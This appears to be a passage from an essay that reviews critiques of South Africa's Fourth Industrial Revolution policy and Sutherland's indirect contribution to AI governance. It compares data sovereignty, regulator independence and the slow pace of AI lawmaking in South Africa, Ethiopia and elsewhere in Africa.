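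Ian Moll, a colleague at Wits, later went further than either. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022), he found little evidence of a revolution across social, political, cultural and economic institutions. He argued that the idea works as an ideology that serves social and economic elites, and that Schwab had shaped and spread it for the interests the WEF represents. This explains why the term appealed to business and political leaders, but it does not mean that every policy adopted under the name is bad.

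Supporters of the programme thought the label could direct attention to real changes. A contribution to Brookings' *A national strategy for harnessing the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) described 4IR as "the great tectonic shift of our time" and said that technologies such as machine learning and AI were creating new ways to improve people's lives. Mbiza and Sinha (2023), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, defended the concept as a possible catalyst for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include reducing poverty and improving health and education. Both worked at the University of Johannesburg, which Marwala had headed while deputy chairperson of Ramaphosa's commission, so they had some connection to the programme they defended.

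AI's progress since 2019 has strengthened the defence in one respect, by showing that a government was right to prepare for it early, whether or not historians come to recognise a fourth industrial revolution. Sutherland's objection about implementation still stands, because faster technology gives a slow state less time to respond. AI's progress also counts against treating it as just one item among eleven, and with hindsight a narrower policy devoted to AI would have been better aimed than one on 4IR.

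### Sutherland's work and AI governance

Sutherland's known contribution to AI governance is indirect, through his work on fourth industrial revolution policy, data protection and the capacity of regulators. He has no known paper on AI itself, and the LINK Centre describes his publications as covering telecommunications.

In the literature on AI, Gagliardone (2024) cites the Politikon article in *Lock-out, lock-in, and networked sovereignty*, when comparing Ramaphosa with Abiy Ahmed, who became Ethiopia's prime minister the same year Ramaphosa became president. Both put digital development and AI at the centre of their plans. Ramaphosa's 4IR strategy attracted most Western investment in African AI, but also criticism, for which Gagliardone cites Sutherland, that its neoliberal rhetoric echoed the WEF. Ethiopia prioritised national interests and followed China's model of promoting innovation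 under firm state control.

Gagliardone, who also works at Wits, shows that the two countries do not fit neatly into American and Chinese camps. Surveillance systems in South Africa's largest cities use facial recognition from Huawei and cameras from Hikvision, both Chinese companies. Ethiopia's leading private AI ventures work with researchers from the diaspora in the United States and Europe. Rhetoric about 4IR is therefore a poor guide to whose technology a country uses.

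Gagliardone's main argument is about control over data. Governments once asserted digital sovereignty mainly by keeping unwanted content out. AI developers need data to train and adapt models, so governments increasingly want to keep data in, or at least to decide who may use data produced in their territory. He examines South Africa's policy on data and cloud computing as one example, and warns that collecting large amounts of data in the hope of profit may achieve little unless a government knows what it wants the data for. Sutherland similarly objected that 4IR was a list of technologies with no choice made among them.

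Gagliardone also objects to accounts that define African states by what they lack compared with a Western ideal, and to indexes that reinforce this picture. He does not direct the objection at Sutherland, but this way of thinking is common in Sutherland's work. The concept of institutional endowment lends itself to such comparisons, and the cybersecurity article measures South Africa largely against richer countries. Sutherland's best defence is that he also judged the state by its own laws, which provided for a Cyber Inspectorate and promised citizens privacy.

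Data protection law now governs some uses of AI. Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions that seriously affect people and are based solely on automated profiling. A bank that let software reject loan applicants this way would have to meet the Act's conditions. The protection depends on an Information Regulator with enough money, skill and independence to investigate, so the delays Sutherland described in 2017 also delayed one of the country's first rules for automated decisions.

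The question of regulator independence also arises with AI in Ethiopia. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) describes how the country's AI institute does research, develops and sells AI products, drafts national policy and regulates private research and development. The institute can therefore regulate its own competitors. Telecoms reformers separated regulators from state monopolies to end the same kind of conflict of interest.

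Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, argues that African AI frameworks import outside models with little adaptation to local knowledge and legal traditions. Sutherland had made much the same criticism of South Africa's cybersecurity framework, although he was more concerned with whether officials could implement it than with the colonial hierarchies Effoduh describes.

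African governments have so far produced many more AI strategies than laws. Yilma and Wodajo list national strategies or policies in countries including Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and Ethiopia, but report proposed legislation only in Ethiopia and Morocco. They conclude that the African Union adopted its continental strategy in July 2024 mainly to present a common position in UN negotiations. The strategy could achieve that without changing how any government regulates AI.

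South Africa is not on their list. The *Diagnostic Report* of the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution appeared in the Government Gazette in October 2020. The communications department published a framework for a national AI policy in August 2024, but by the end of 2025 the government had adopted neither a final policy nor an AI law. Progress on the cybersecurity framework was similarly slow, as one would expect from Sutherland's diagnosis. But delay alone is weak evidence of a particularly South African problem, because the European Union, with far stronger institutions, took six years to move from its first AI strategy in 2018 to its AI Act in 2024.
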